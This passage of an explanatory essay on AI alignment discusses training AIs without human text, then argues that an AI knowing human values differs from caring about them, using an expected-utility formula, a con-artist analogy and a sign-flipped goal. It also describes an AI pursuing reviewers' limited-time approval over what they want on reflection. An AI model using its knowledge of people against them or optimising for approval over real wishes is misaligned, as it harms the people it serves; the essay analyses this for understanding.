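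Developers could avoid the problem by using no human text. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI in a computer-generated virtual world. AlphaGo Zero and the network that learned planetary orbits were trained without human text, and there is no reason to think either knows anything about people. Shah gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These systems show that an AI can master a narrow technical task without understanding human psychology, but none of them can do science in general. Language models do best on research problems in physics. Shah said he would probably bet against anyone training an AI to reason well across the sciences without having it learn from humans, because learning from humans is so much easier.

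Developers can build an AI that knows nothing about people or one with broad scientific ability, but they do not yet have a proven way to get both in one system.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Much alignment research does the opposite and tries to use an AI's knowledge of people to make it safer. Human values are too complicated to write down, so researchers hope that an AI can learn them from what people say, do and approve of. It could then fill in what an instruction leaves out. If the man from the office asks an assistant to stop his colleague being angry with him, one that understands people will infer that he wants help apologising, not to have her dismissed. On this view, it is good that people are comparatively easy for language models to model.

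The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A con artist may know exactly how much a widow values her savings, and he uses that knowledge to take them. A simple model of decision-making shows why the two can come apart. Suppose an AI chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*), added up over all possible outcomes *o*.

Here *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to a given outcome, and *U*(*o*) is how much the AI wants that outcome. Knowing more about people makes the AI's estimates of *P* more accurate but doesn't determine *U*. The reversed goal that worries Kumar and Garrabrant, for example, would replace *U* with −*U* and leave *P* unchanged.

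Knowledge of human values can still make alignment easier. If describing those values from scratch took a million bits, an AI that already had the right concept might need only a few dozen more to pick it out from the others it had learned. Developers would still have to make sure that training picked out the right one. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from what they approve of with limited time and information. An AI that pursued either would get the same reward whenever the reviewers judged correctly. To favour the first, developers would need examples of reviewers approving something bad and later discovering their mistake. If the reviewers had approved a bad transit system, they might not find out until passengers had been using it for years.
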